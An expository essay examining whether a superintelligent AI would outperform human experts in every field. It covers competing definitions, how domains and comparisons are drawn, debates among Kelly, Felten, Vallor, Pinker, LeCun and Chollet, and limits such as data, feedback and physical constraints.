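# Whether superhuman AI would exceed experts in every domain, and what embodied human experience adds

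## The two claims and what "every domain" means

Superhuman AI, or superintelligence, is a hypothetical artificial intelligence that greatly exceeds the best human performance in all or nearly all fields. People often make one of two claims about it. One is that an AI far more capable than people would outdo human experts in every field, from number theory to nursing to diplomacy. The other is that a system that never had a body or lived a human life would lack some understanding, especially of why people cause social and environmental failures such as segregated cities or depleted fisheries.

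The two claims conflict only if the knowledge a machine lacks affects its performance. Suppose a diplomat's skill depends on knowing at first hand what humiliation does to a person, and no amount of reading supplies this knowledge. Good diplomats would then outperform the machine. But if the missing knowledge makes no difference to how well the machine negotiates, predicts or advises, it can still outperform them, and both claims are true. Much of the dispute is about which case holds in which field.

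Most of the current argument is about language models. A language model is a neural network, a program with a very large number of adjustable values. Engineers train it to predict text, then to answer questions and carry out tasks. Multimodal models also take in images, sound or video. An agent is an AI system that takes actions over many steps towards a goal. For example, a chatbot answers a question about a tax return, while an agent opens the files, fills in the form and checks the totals. Researchers use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, to compare systems with each other and with people. A benchmark can only contain tasks that its makers were able to write down and score, so some fields have many good benchmarks and others have almost none.

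### What "superintelligence" has meant

The mathematician I. J. Good, who had been chief statistician in Alan Turing's wartime code-breaking team, gave an early and still influential definition. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, described a machine able to "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". That is a severe standard, since it covers every intellectual activity and takes the cleverest person as the yardstick. The conclusion Good drew from it needs much less. Designing machines is itself an intellectual activity, so a machine that surpassed people at it could design better machines, those could design better ones again, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. For this argument it is enough that the machine is superior at designing machines. It could be hopeless at consoling a child and the explosion would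 go ahead. (Good also wrote that memory and meaning need "embodiment" in such a machine. He meant a physical representation, of the kind that brain cells provide, and was not asking for a machine with limbs and senses.)

Nick Bostrom's *How Long Before Superintelligence* (1998, reprinted in a philosophy journal in 2006) defines a superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", and explicitly includes scientific creativity, general wisdom and social skills. A system that was brilliant at physics but clumsy with people would therefore not qualify. Bostrom left open whether a superintelligence is conscious. Because the definition compares what minds can do, proving that a machine has no experiences would not show that it falls short of superintelligence.

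Bostrom's later and better-known wording comes from his book *Superintelligence* (2014). It describes a superintelligence as a mind that goes far beyond human "cognitive performance" in "virtually all domains of interest", as quoted by the philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026). "Cognitive" limits the comparison to thinking, and "of interest" doesn't specify whose interest counts.

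Policy documents have adopted this wording with small changes. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes AI vastly better than humans at "nearly all cognitive tasks". In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with large-scale risks from technology, published its *Statement on Superintelligence*, which calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it will be safe and controllable, and strong public support. The statement had 71,390 signatures by July 2026. Its preamble describes systems that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". The institute's press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), uses a weaker definition, requiring only that AI outperform all humans at "most"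 cognitive tasks. A system that outperformed everyone at 60% of cognitive tasks would meet the press release's definition but fall far short of the statement's.

All the definitions after Good's contain a hedge ("practically", "virtually", "nearly", "essentially" or "most"), so a machine could meet any of them and still lose to human experts in some field. If we instead define superintelligence as AI that beats experts in every field, the claim that it would do so is true by definition, and we learn nothing from it about any machine that people might build. The claim has content only if it means that an AI far ahead of people in some fields, such as science, engineering and strategy, would also be ahead in the rest. There are general reasons to expect this, but they need a separate argument, and we first have to establish which fields remain.

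### What counts as a domain

A domain here is a field of activity with recognised standards of better and worse performance. "Every domain" can then cover three quite different sets of activities.

The narrowest meaning of "every domain" is work that a person can do at a computer, such as proving theorems, drafting contracts, reading scans, writing software or planning a campaign. Most of the definitions above cover cognitive tasks, which is a similar category but not the same one. A psychotherapist's work, for example, is cognitive, but much of it depends on being in the room with the patient.

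A wider reading covers all work, including that of electricians, surgeons and midwives. On this reading, AI would also need hands or an equivalent, and it could fail through poor dexterity even if its reasoning is sound. Someone who denies that AI will outdo experts "in every domain" because robots are clumsy therefore isn't disagreeing with someone who means only desk work.

A large survey suggests how much this can matter. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) questioned 2,778 researchers in the autumn of 2023. Some were asked when unaided machines would be able to accomplish every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers, and their combined forecast gave even odds by 2047. Others were asked the same about every *occupation*, and the even-odds date was 2116. The gap surprised the survey team, since an occupation is more or less a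 bundle of tasks, and they do not know its cause. They suggest that respondents may have pictured physical manipulation when they thought of occupations but not when they thought of tasks. The occupations question may also have drawn later dates because its respondents had just been made to think about particular jobs, including truck driver and surgeon. The dates are three years old and have held up poorly as forecasts, but the gap is still a reason to be careful with the word "every", because two phrases that look nearly equivalent produced answers about seventy years apart.

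The widest territory includes roles in which being human is part of the job. Grace and colleagues told their respondents to ignore aspects of work where being human is an intrinsic advantage, and gave acceptance as a jury member as the example. A few others show that this set is less uniform than it looks:

- A juror holds a legal status. A machine might weigh evidence better than any twelve citizens, and it would still not be one of the citizens whom the accused has a right to be judged by.
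- A witness tells a court what he or she saw, under oath, and faces punishment for lying. A camera may supply a better record of the street, but nobody can cross-examine it about why it looked away.
- A peer counsellor supports people through an illness or a crisis that he or she has also been through.
- A sponsor in a recovery group such as Alcoholics Anonymous is a sober member who guides a newer one, and the sponsor's own history of drinking is the qualification.

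The machine lacks the standing to serve as a juror or a witness, and greater skill would not supply it. The counsellor and the sponsor are harder cases, because their history might matter in two ways. It may give them knowledge that outsiders do not have. It may also matter simply because the other person knows about it. Advice that would be insulting from a stranger can be bearable from someone who "has been where I am". A machine that understood addiction perfectly would have the knowledge, but it would still lack the history that can make the same advice bearable.

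Counting such roles as domains makes the claim that AI would exceed people in every domain false for a fairly trivial reason, while excluding them leaves a claim that covers less of human life than "every" suggests. It is sensible to set aside only the part of a role that consists in being human. A machine could still outperform people at the skills that remain, such as weighing evidence as a juror or knowing what to say to someone on their third day without a drink.

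### Whom the machine would have to beat

"Exceed experts" is as loose as "every domain". The lowest standard is the typical practitioner. Bostrom reported surveys of AI researchers that defined human-level machine intelligence as the ability to carry out most human professions "at least as well as a typical human". This presumably means a typical member of the profession, since a typical human cannot perform surgery. The questionnaire, which *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025) prints in an appendix, then asked how soon afterwards a machine would surpass *any* human in most professions. By Bostrom's account, the combined answers put a 10 per cent chance on this taking at most two years and a 75 per cent chance on at most thirty. So the respondents saw a real gap between the ordinary professional and the best one, and they disagreed about how long it would take to close.

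Good, Bostrom and the 2025 statement compare AI with the best individual, which is the natural standard for a claim about experts. But real experts seldom work alone or without tools. A surgeon has an anaesthetist, nurses and an imaging department, and a historian has archives and colleagues who read the drafts. Exceeding a team with tools is much harder than exceeding one person. If the tools include AI, the team may be using the same system it is being compared with. The useful question is then whether the people still add anything. If the team with the system does no better than the system alone, the system has exceeded the team.

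Experts can also be compared with AI at a larger scale than the team, as part of an institution such as a public health agency, a central bank or a whole scientific discipline. Bostrom denied in 1998 that such bodies are superintelligences. He argued that they can do things no individual can, but are not intellects and do worse than a single brain at many tasks, such as holding a real-time conversation. *Superintelligence 5*, a discussion of Bostrom's book, complicates the point with the example of a shop that stops someone from stealing chewing gum. The company reacts as fast as a person guarding their own gum would, because it had already worked out its procedures and put a guard by the door. Institutions store much of their knowledge this way, in rules and habits that no member could recite in full. By 2014 Bostrom was using a still larger yardstick. In a passage that Chilson and Schwitzgebel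 quote, a growing system reaches the human baseline, then humanity's combined intellectual capability, and only after that "strong superintelligence".

An AI might outperform the best epidemiologist years before it outperformed a health agency. Some of the agency's advantage would come from its laboratories, field staff and legal power to close a restaurant rather than from intellect. A fair comparison would give the machine similar means or take them away from the agency. Debates about superhuman AI rarely specify the terms of comparison, which explains a common stalemate in which one side points to a machine that outscored doctors on diagnosis, the other replies that no machine can run a hospital, and both can be right.

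### Why an average cannot establish the claim

Reports of AI progress often combine many tests into one score, which hides the individual results. Suppose we score performance from 0 to 100 in each of five fields and, for simplicity, the best human expert in each field scores 80.

| Field | Best human expert | System | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number theory | 80 | 98 | +18 |
| Contract law | 80 | 96 | +16 |
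| Reading X-rays | 80 | 95 | +15 |
| Translation | 80 | 97 | +17 |
| Mediating family disputes | 80 | 35 | −45 |
| Average | 80 | 84.2 | +4.2 |

The system beats the experts on average and in four fields out of five, but it does very badly as a mediator, so it has not exceeded experts in every field. Further progress in the other four fields would not change this. Raising the first four scores to 100 would lift the average to 87 but leave the families no better off. The claim requires the smallest number in the last column to be above zero, and an average does not show whether it is.

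The average also depends on how the fields are weighted and divided. Equal weighting gives mediation a fifth of the total. If it counted for more than about 27 per cent, the human experts would come out ahead. Dividing the fields differently can have the same effect. If mediation is split into custody disputes and inheritance disputes, with the same scores of 80 and 35 in each, there are six fields and the system's average drops to 76, below the experts', though neither the system nor the experts have changed. Chilson and Schwitzgebel make this point about any single measure of general intelligence. Whatever score a system gets under one model of intelligence, it will get a very different score under another model that is about as plausible.

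The 80s in the column, however, belong to five different people. The number theorist would probably score very low at contract law, and no human being comes near 80 in all five fields. The system is therefore far more capable overall than any individual alive, even though one of the experts still outscores it in one field. A system could become more capable than any person long before it became better than experts at everything.

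### Many dimensions and no ladder

The technology writer Kevin Kelly (2017) based a general objection on this kind of unevenness. His Technium essay *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* contains two arguments that need different answers.

The first is about the concept of superhuman AI. Intelligence is many separate abilities, and different minds combine them differently, so Kelly considers the phrase "smarter than humans" meaningless. He argues that people who talk about superhuman AI picture intelligence as a ladder, with small animals on the low rungs, people higher up and machines about to climb past them. But nobody can rank a parrot, a dolphin, a horse, a squirrel and an octopus by intelligence. A squirrel, for example, remembers where it left several thousand acorns, which no person could do, but it is dim in other ways.

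Ed Felten, a computer scientist at Princeton, replied in *Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*, on the blog of the university's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP). He grants that intelligence may have many dimensions but denies that the conclusion follows. Playing centre field in baseball takes running, throwing, hitting for accuracy, hitting for power and other skills. Every major-league centre fielder is vastly better at it than Felten because each of them beats him at every one of those skills. This comparison requires neither a single scale nor weights for the different skills. Mathematicians say that one list of scores dominates another when it is higher in every entry. Many pairs of lists, including those for the squirrel and the person, cannot be ranked this way, but others can.

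The claim that AI would exceed experts in every field is therefore not meaningless. It is a claim of dominance, which makes sense whether or not intelligence can be measured on a single scale. The hedged definitions are less clear, because saying that a system is ahead in "virtually all" domains requires counting domains, and the mediation example shows how much the result depends on how they are divided. That lack of clarity is part of the reason the hedged version is harder to refute than the claim about every field, which a single counterexample would refute.

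A commenter on Felten's post pointed out another weakness. We know the component skills of a centre fielder fairly well and can measure them, but we have no such list for intelligence. Being better at every skill on a list doesn't show superiority at skills nobody thought to list. If some human abilities are hard to name, as skilled practitioners often report, a list would miss those in particular.

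Kelly's second argument, from engineering, is that no design can be optimal in every respect, so a mind that does everything will be like a Swiss-army knife, passable at each job but outstanding at none. Two centuries after the industrial revolution, machines as a class can outrun, outlift and outcut any human body, yet no single machine beats an average person at everything that person does. Kelly expects that artificial minds will likewise exceed us in many dimensions, but that "no one entity will do all we do better".

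The trade-offs are real, but they imply only that a generalist machine will lose to the best possible specialist machine. The claim at issue compares the generalist with human specialists, and the engineer's maxim gives no reason to think that people are anywhere near the best possible. *There are no free lunches, but organic lunches are super expensive*, an essay in reply to Kelly, supports this point with biology. Human brains evolved under constraints that a data centre does not share: a skull that has to fit through the birth canal, a tight energy budget, slow nerve fibres, and the need to get along with a small group. People who are good at one kind of mental task also tend to be good at others, which is not what one would expect if each ability came at the expense of the rest. The essay adds that an artificial system might switch between styles of thinking as the job required. Beyond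 the essay's argument, software can also call other software, so a general system can play chess as well as a chess engine by handing it the position.

The same essay, however, settles for a narrower claim than "every domain". It is concerned with whether AI could be dangerous, and for that purpose it requires only that AI be superior in the skills that matter for predicting and controlling the world. That may be all an argument about danger needs, but it gives no reason yet to think that AI would also be better than humans at nursing.

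Chilson and Schwitzgebel offer the most careful recent version of Kelly's position. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments. Because there are enormously many goals and environments, they expect AI to be a "strange intelligence", superhuman at some things and subhuman at others, sometimes within a single field. They think we will probably keep some areas of advantage as long as machines are built differently from us. They also argue that a high score on an IQ test does not show that a system has great general ability, and that a ridiculous mistake does not show that it lacks such ability, any more than an optical illusion shows that people lack it.

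How far their prediction counts against the first claim depends on how finely human activity is divided. If the divisions are fine enough, people will almost certainly stay ahead at something, perhaps at recognising a particular relative's mood, but a task that narrow isn't what people mean by a domain. In recognised fields such as nursing, diplomacy or number theory, small, idiosyncratic advantages on both sides tend to cancel out, and it is an open question whether any large human advantage would remain. Felten expected machines to pass people gradually, in one dimension after another, with a long period in which each side is better at some things. This view is compatible with Kelly's many dimensions and differs from Kelly's only about where the process ends.

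### Whether "superhuman" shrinks the human

Shannon Vallor, a philosopher at the University of Edinburgh, objects to the word "superhuman". In *The Danger Of Superhuman AI Is Not What You Think*, Vallor (2024) recounts an exchange at a machine learning conference in September 2023 with Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner who had been warning that people might lose control of superhuman AI. Vallor asked how a system with no capacity for conscious self-reflection, empathy or moral intelligence becomes superhuman merely by solving problems faster, and added, "Aren't *we* more than that?"

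Vallor argues that calling a machine "superhuman" depends on first reducing human beings to performers of economically useful tasks, so that a machine that performs those tasks better counts as having surpassed them. Vallor thinks this does harm whatever the machines turn out to do, because people who accept the reduction will come to value their own agency less. The surveys make the same reduction. Grace and colleagues compared machines with "human workers" and asked whether the machines would be both better and cheaper. That comparison leaves out activities such as sitting with a dying friend, which is not a task in that sense and is not judged by its cost.

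A defender of the term "superhuman" could reply that only the surveys use an economic yardstick, while the older definitions are broader. Good wrote of all intellectual activities, paid or unpaid, and Bostrom explicitly included wisdom and social skills. Bostrom also openly and deliberately left consciousness out of the comparison. In this usage, "superhuman" describes performance, and someone who calls a crane's strength superhuman isn't ranking the crane above the docker. The defender could add that performance is what matters for control, because a system that outplans every general is dangerous whether or not it feels anything. Vallor agrees that putting powerful and unreliable systems into defence and critical infrastructure is dangerous and that governing them is urgent, but she denies that making this case requires the word "superhuman".

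These answers meet part of the objection. Vallor's list mixes things that can be done well or badly with things that are not performances. Empathy includes noticing that someone is frightened and finding the right words, which a machine might do better or worse than a good nurse. It also includes being moved by the fear, which no score measures. Moral intelligence includes judging hard cases well, and perhaps also being someone who can answer for the judgement afterwards. The first claim covers only the performances, and evidence can bear on those. In 2023, for instance, O'Shaughnessy, in *How Hype Over AI Superintelligence Could Lead Policy Astray*, expected emotional intelligence and leadership to be especially hard to replicate, a forecast that results can confirm or refute. A defender can concede that machines lack the rest without weakening the first claim, but can then no longer let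 "superhuman" suggest "more than human".

The concession assumes that one half can exist without the other, so that a machine could respond to fear as well as the best nurse without ever having been afraid. Anyone who thinks that understanding people requires a body or a human life will deny this, at least for some fields.

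## The argument that no field is exempt

Nursing, diplomacy and psychotherapy are natural places to look for a lasting human advantage, because so much in them depends on what one person can tell about another. The general argument against any such exception does not examine these fields one at a time. It starts from what all human expertise has in common:

1. Expert skill in any field is the work of a physical brain.
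2. Nothing holds performance at the human level, and machines have advantages in speed, memory, copying and shared learning.
3. The same learning methods work across fields.
4. Where a machine still trails the experts, it lacks data or practice, and its builders (or the machine itself) can supply them.

If all four steps hold, no field is permanently out of AI's reach. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, rely on most of these steps in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They treat intelligence as predicting events and steering them towards a chosen outcome. Every profession involves both. A nurse, for example, predicts which patient will get worse overnight and steers staff attention to that patient.

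The argument concludes only that a superhuman AI could exceed experts in every field. Someone could accept every premise and still expect a given system to be a poor nurse, because nobody had collected the information it needed. The claim that a superhuman AI *would* exceed experts everywhere also assumes that somebody will collect the missing information in each field. That assumption is safe for a lucrative field, but less safe for one like church-organ tuning.

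### From a physical brain to a computer program

Few AI researchers dispute that skill comes from the brain. The brain is a physical organ that somehow holds whatever a great surgeon or negotiator knows, so matter in the right arrangement can produce expert skill. But the argument also requires that a computer can carry out the same process, and a computer may not be able to carry out every physical process.

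Jobst Landgrebe, who works on AI in industry, and the philosopher Barry Smith dispute this step in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022). They accept that the mind is physical, but argue that a machine could match human intelligence only by running a mathematical model of what the brain does, and that no such model can exist. The brain, they say, is a complex system, meaning that its parts and their interactions keep changing, it depends on its surroundings, and its behaviour never settles into stable statistics. A model, whether a set of equations or a trained network, works only where the future resembles the data it was built from. They extend the argument to conversations and societies, which are complex systems involving many brains.

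The best reply is that a machine only has to produce results as good as the brain's, which it could do without modeling the brain. Engineers have often matched natural abilities by other means, as they did with flight. Landgrebe and Smith expected machines never to master conversation, but language models now converse fluently, even though nobody has equations for conversation. Their argument also applies to people. A diplomat has no mathematical model of a foreign government and relies on partial regularities, which a machine might also learn. If a revolution breaks all of those regularities, the diplomat can't predict what will happen either. The reply doesn't answer the whole objection, because a system trained on the past may cope worse than a person when society changes in a new way. Whether it does is an empirical question that the mathematics of complex systems does not settle.

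A related worry is chaos, in which small uncertainties grow exponentially until reliable prediction fails. Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, report that single neurons and small neural networks in the brain can behave chaotically, which would make it much harder to copy a particular brain in software. But matching a brain's skill is a different task from copying the brain. A commenter on their essay pointed out that people reliably do improbable things, such as travelling to the moon, and that whatever makes them reliable cannot depend on details that chaos makes unpredictable. If a brain does use some randomness, software could use a random number generator instead.

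### Room above the best people

Heninger and Johnson describe two kinds of task that might leave little room to outperform people. Some tasks are so easy that people already do them almost perfectly. A careful child never loses at noughts and crosses, so a superintelligence could only draw against one. Other tasks are so hard that nobody can do them well, such as forecasting the weather on a given day next year. The machine and the expert would tie on both kinds, so strictly speaking, "exceeds experts in every field" has to mean that the machine does better wherever it is possible to do better.

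Between those extremes, the human level has no special status. Kaj Sotala, in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (2017), cites a forecasting tournament on world events in which the best amateurs, known as superforecasters, had a first-year error score of 0.25, against 0.37 for the other entrants. Lower is better, and random guessing scores 0.5. The superforecasters had no special expertise on most questions, but they predicted events 300 days away more accurately than the others predicted events 100 days away. Ordinary performance was therefore far from the best possible. Sotala adds that people imagining how a situation will unfold can handle about three causal factors and six steps, probably because of limits on working memory, while computer models can include thousands of variables.

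Some critics also argue from the theory of computation that AI can never do much better than people, because for many problems the computing power required rises so steeply with the problem's size that a slightly larger case becomes infeasible. Gwern replies in *Complexity no Bar to AI* that this argument ignores the extra resources a machine can use and the large rewards that a small advantage can bring. For example, a sprinter who is two per cent faster than the field wins nearly every race.

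The psychologist Steven Pinker doubts that "superintelligence" names anything real. In a 2022 exchange that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson published as *More AI debate between me and Steven Pinker!*, Pinker compares it with "superpower". Being able to list flight, X-ray vision and enormous strength, and to recognise Superman, does not show that a single advanced physiology provides all of these, or that athletes could reach it by taking more steroids. We build machines that fly and machines that see through flesh, each with its own technology. Pinker thinks the same applies to intelligence. IQ scores summarise differences among people, much as a consumer magazine's overall rating summarises differences among cars, and an engineer learns nothing from extending the scale upwards.

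Aaronson answers that if we could recognise superintelligence when we saw it, the only remaining question is whether physics allows it. His proposed test is a mind as far beyond the mathematician John von Neumann as von Neumann was beyond an average person. Like the essay that answered Kelly, Aaronson points to the limits under which the brain evolved. He says it was not selected for algebraic number theory, and he sees no reason to think it is near the physical maximum. He answers the charge of bundling unrelated powers by pointing to the computer. A nineteenth-century sceptic could have asked what use there was in one device that plays music, keeps a calendar, sends messages and does hard sums.

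The computer is a good answer to the claim that such bundles are incoherent, but it doesn't address Pinker's practical point that each ability may need its own hard engineering. His example was driving, where it had taken years and huge investment to produce a system for that one task. Aaronson thought this was a disagreement about timescales. Language models have since weakened Pinker's case, because one network, with one general course of training, now writes software, drafts contracts and proves theorems. Whether that breadth extends to every field depends on how the network learns and what there is for it to learn from.

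### What ten thousand copies can do

Bostrom distinguished three possible forms of superintelligence, which Sotala summarises. A speed superintelligence thinks faster than people. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds whose joint performance far exceeds that of any existing group. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a person and vastly smarter.

Yudkowsky and Soares give a rough calculation for speed. Transistors switch billions of times a second, while even a fast neuron fires only about a hundred times. Even if it took a thousand transistor operations to do the work of one firing, a machine could run a human-quality mind ten thousand times faster. This calculation compares hardware speeds and assumes we know how to write such a mind. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, gave a lower estimate in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024),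 supposing that powerful AI would work at 10 to 100 times human speed.

A recent result makes it possible to put numbers on copying. In September 2026 OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. By the company's account in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the group of agents that found the proof had about 10,000 members working at once, and the answer came 88 hours after the first agents started. Multiplying the two gives

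10,000 agents × 88 hours = 880,000 agent-hours.

A year has 8,760 hours, so this comes to about 100 years of work without rest. At 2,000 working hours a year, it would be 440 years, or eleven forty-year careers.

The figure is an upper limit because OpenAI moved agents onto the problem during the run, many of them after a smaller group had solved a related question in about 50 hours. If all 10,000 agents worked only for the remaining 38 hours, the total falls to 380,000 agent-hours, or about 43 years.

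An agent-hour also differs from an hour of a person's time. The agents produced about 130 billion tokens, the word fragments that language models write in. Over 880,000 hours, that is nearly 150,000 tokens per agent per hour, or about 110,000 words at the usual three-quarters of a word per token. A person talking steadily says about 9,000 words an hour. By this crude measure, each agent worked at least twelve times as fast as a person speaks, which is in the lower part of Amodei's range. OpenAI's executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). If that means less than ten million, an agent-hour cost at most about $11 using the 880,000-hour total, or about $26 using the 380,000-hour total.

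Even so, a hundred years of agent time is very different from a hundred-year career, because no agent had more than 88 hours. A mathematician of sixty chooses problems in light of mistakes made at thirty, and each year's work builds on the last. Ten thousand agents with the same training all start in the same place, and left alone, many would try the same idea. To counter this, OpenAI's researchers encouraged groups to explore different approaches, then passed on the most useful insights from each group. This let knowledge build up in sequence, but only over a few days.

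Computer engineers express the general point as Amdahl's law. If a share *s* of a job has to happen in sequence and *N* workers divide up the rest, the job gets faster by a factor of

1 / (*s* + (1 − *s*)/*N*).

With 10,000 workers and 5 per cent of the job that must be done in sequence, the speedup factor is about 20. Adding a million more workers would barely change it, because the sequential part already takes up nearly all the time. Magnus Vinding, in *When Machines Improve Machines*, argues similarly that in the economy, even a million times as many agents writing better software would soon be waiting for hardware and energy.

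A proof is unusually well suited to being divided up. The agents could do all of it on computers, and software could check the result, which took another 17 hours. An oncologist's knowledge of how a treated cancer behaves over ten years is harder to get this way. Ten thousand copies could each observe a different patient for 88 hours and together see every stage of the disease, but none of them would have treated a patient and then watched what happened in the ninth year.

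Shared learning makes up for some of this. During the run, OpenAI replaced the agents' model with a version that had received more training, so they all improved at once. A hospital cannot do that with its nurses, because each has to learn the job separately, and much of what an experienced nurse knows is lost at retirement. If a machine did follow patients for ten years, every later copy could start with what it had learned.

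### Whether one method can learn everything

The evidence that learning methods carry over between fields is now substantial. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaZero program learned Go, chess and the Japanese game shogi from only their rules, and became superhuman at each within 24 hours of practice. Vinding cautions that such programs learn by fairly resource-intensive trial and error and rely on readily available feedback, which many fields do not offer. Language models have extended a single method much further, to fields with no rules to start from.

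A mathematical result seems to rule out this kind of generality. David Wolpert and William Macready proved the "no free lunch" theorems for search in 1997, and Wolpert had already proved similar ones for learning. Under these theorems, any two methods perform exactly the same when averaged over every possible problem of a given kind, with each problem counted equally, so a method that does better than another on some problems must do worse on others.

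For example, suppose each of three days is either wet or dry, which makes eight possible sequences. A forecaster sees Monday and Tuesday and has to predict Wednesday. The rule "same as Tuesday" is right in four of the eight sequences, and so is "opposite of Tuesday". No rule can do better, because whatever happened on the first two days, Wednesday is wet in one sequence and dry in the other.

This result depends on counting all eight sequences equally, but real weather tends to persist. If each day has a 70 per cent chance of repeating the one before, "same as Tuesday" is right 70 per cent of the time and its opposite 30 per cent. The theorems average over all logically possible worlds, and in nearly all of those the past is no guide to the future. Our world has regularities, and learning means finding them.

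The theorems also don't settle whether machines can outperform people. They apply to brains as much as to software, so if they ruled out general intelligence in machines, they would rule it out in people too. Under the theorems, a machine could outperform people on every problem anyone has ever cared about, provided it did worse than them on an equal share of patternless problems that nobody will ever set.

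Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who led AI research at Meta for many years, holds that there is no such thing as general intelligence and that human intelligence is highly specialised. He supported this with a calculation in a public exchange with Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, in December 2025. The optic nerve has about a million fibres. If each is either on or off, there are 2^1,000,000 possible patterns. A visual task is a rule that answers yes or no to each pattern, so there are 2^(2^1,000,000) possible rules. Describing all the connections in a brain takes at most about 3.2 × 10^15 bits, so a brain can embody at most 2^(3.2 × 10^15) rules, a vanishingly small fraction of the total.

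Hassabis replied that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. No finite system can master every rule, but a general one can in principle learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Nearly all the rules LeCun counts are also noise, of the kind that makes the no-free-lunch theorem true. LeCun's view gives little reason to think human experts will stay ahead, and he has long said that machines will eventually surpass people in every domain where people are intelligent. If evolution specialised us, it didn't do so for most modern professions. But it did prepare us to live with other people, so a human advantage in reading faces and motives might last longer than one in tax law.

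François Chollet, an AI researcher known for designing tests of machine reasoning, argues in *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion* (2017) that intelligence is always tied to a situation. A mind develops with a particular body, in a particular environment and culture. Chollet doubts that a human brain in an octopus's body would survive for long. Most people with extremely high IQs achieve nothing extraordinary, and he infers that their circumstances limit them more than their brains do. He also argues that most of our problem-solving ability lies outside individual brains, in language, books, tools and institutions.

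Chollet's argument has some force against its target, the idea that one machine could rapidly improve itself without limit. It is weaker against the claim that AI would exceed experts. Language models learn from civilisation's written record and use its software, and their builders can place copies in many situations at once, so the machine would not be an isolated brain. Yudkowsky, in a reply the same year, pointed out that the abilities our ancestors needed for stone tools and small-group politics turned out to be enough for going to the moon, so skills can apply far beyond the situation that produced them. Chollet's view does imply that a machine missing some part of the human situation, most obviously a body, could miss the skills that depend on it.

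### Where the practice would come from

The last premise, that remaining gaps are gaps in data or practice, draws on research into how people become experts, which Sotala summarises. Experts build up mental representations, which are stored patterns they use to recognise a situation, pick out the cues that matter, predict what will happen next and decide what to do. In one well-known case, a fire lieutenant's crew was spraying a kitchen fire that did not respond to water. The room was too hot and strangely quiet. The lieutenant ordered everyone out without knowing why, and moments later the floor collapsed into a burning basement. The lieutenant at first credited extrasensory perception, but had intuitively noticed that the scene did not fit the pattern of an ordinary kitchen fire.

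This account also applies to machine learning systems, which pick out the few features that matter in a mass of data. But it holds that practice builds expertise only when there is feedback. The psychologist James Shanteau sorted professions by how well their experienced members perform. Weather forecasters, chess masters, test pilots and accountants did well. Clinical psychologists, court judges, parole officers, personnel selectors and intelligence analysts did badly. A forecaster learns the next day whether it rained, but an intelligence analyst faces a new kind of case each time and may never find out who was right.

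Many of the professions on the poor list involve judging people, which is where a lasting human advantage seemed most likely. An AI would need less skill to exceed the experts in those fields, but it would also have less to learn from, because the feedback that never reached the experts is missing from their written records too. Sometimes the feedback exists but is scattered. A parole officer hears little about most former cases, while a system with access to court records could follow 100,000 of them. In other fields, the connection between the signs and the outcome is too weak. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, whom Sotala cites, put share prices and long-range political forecasts in that category, and more practice at those would help neither people nor AI.

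More intelligence can replace some data, as a clever student needs fewer examples, but only up to a point. The pseudonymous essay *Inference Speed is Not Unbounded* criticises stories in which a superintelligence works out nearly everything from almost no data. Pinker made the same complaint about medicine in the exchange with Aaronson, remarking that nobody will cure cancer by training a network on half a trillion diseases and their cures. No such collection exists, and someone would have to do the experiments to produce it.

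That makes this premise the weakest of the four, at least on any short timescale. The missing practice often has to come from real wards, classrooms and negotiations, where it is slow, expensive and sometimes dangerous. But a shortage of data does not by itself favour human experts. There have been only a handful of nuclear crises, and no living diplomat has had much practice at them either. People keep an advantage only where they have data that a machine cannot get. Most of what experts know comes from sources such as case files, measurements and watching others at work, and it is hard to see why a machine could not use these too. What people learn by being hungry, ashamed or bereaved is a better candidate for a lasting advantage, if it improves performance and the written record does not already convey enough of it.

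### What limits the returns to intelligence

Being better than every expert is still a long way from being able to do anything. Amodei borrows an idea from economics to explain the difference. An air force needs both planes and pilots, and once it runs out of planes, hiring more pilots hardly helps. In the same way, extra intelligence helps only until something else runs short. Amodei lists five such things:

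- **The speed of the outside world.** Cells and animals grow at their own pace, and experiments often have to run in sequence because each depends on the result of the last.
- **Missing data.** Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few accelerator results to choose between them. Smarter physicists would be in much the same position, unless they could get a bigger accelerator built sooner.
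- **Intrinsic complexity.** Some systems are chaotic, and even a very powerful AI could predict them only slightly further ahead than we can.
- **Constraints from people.** Laws, habits and governments slow down many technologies that work well, and Amodei gives nuclear power as an example.
- **Physical law.** Nothing travels faster than light, and a chip can hold only so many transistors before it becomes unreliable.

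Chaos limits prediction because small measurement errors grow exponentially. If the error in a forecast doubles every two days, halving the initial measurement error extends the useful forecast by two days, and measuring a thousand times more precisely extends it by about twenty. Each further twenty days requires another thousandfold improvement in precision. Heninger and Johnson suggest that chaos in the brain may also make some human behaviour unpredictable to any observer, and so make people harder to manipulate. A commenter objected that prediction is only part of intelligence. A good pinball player can't predict where the ball will be in a minute, but keeps it where the flippers can control it.

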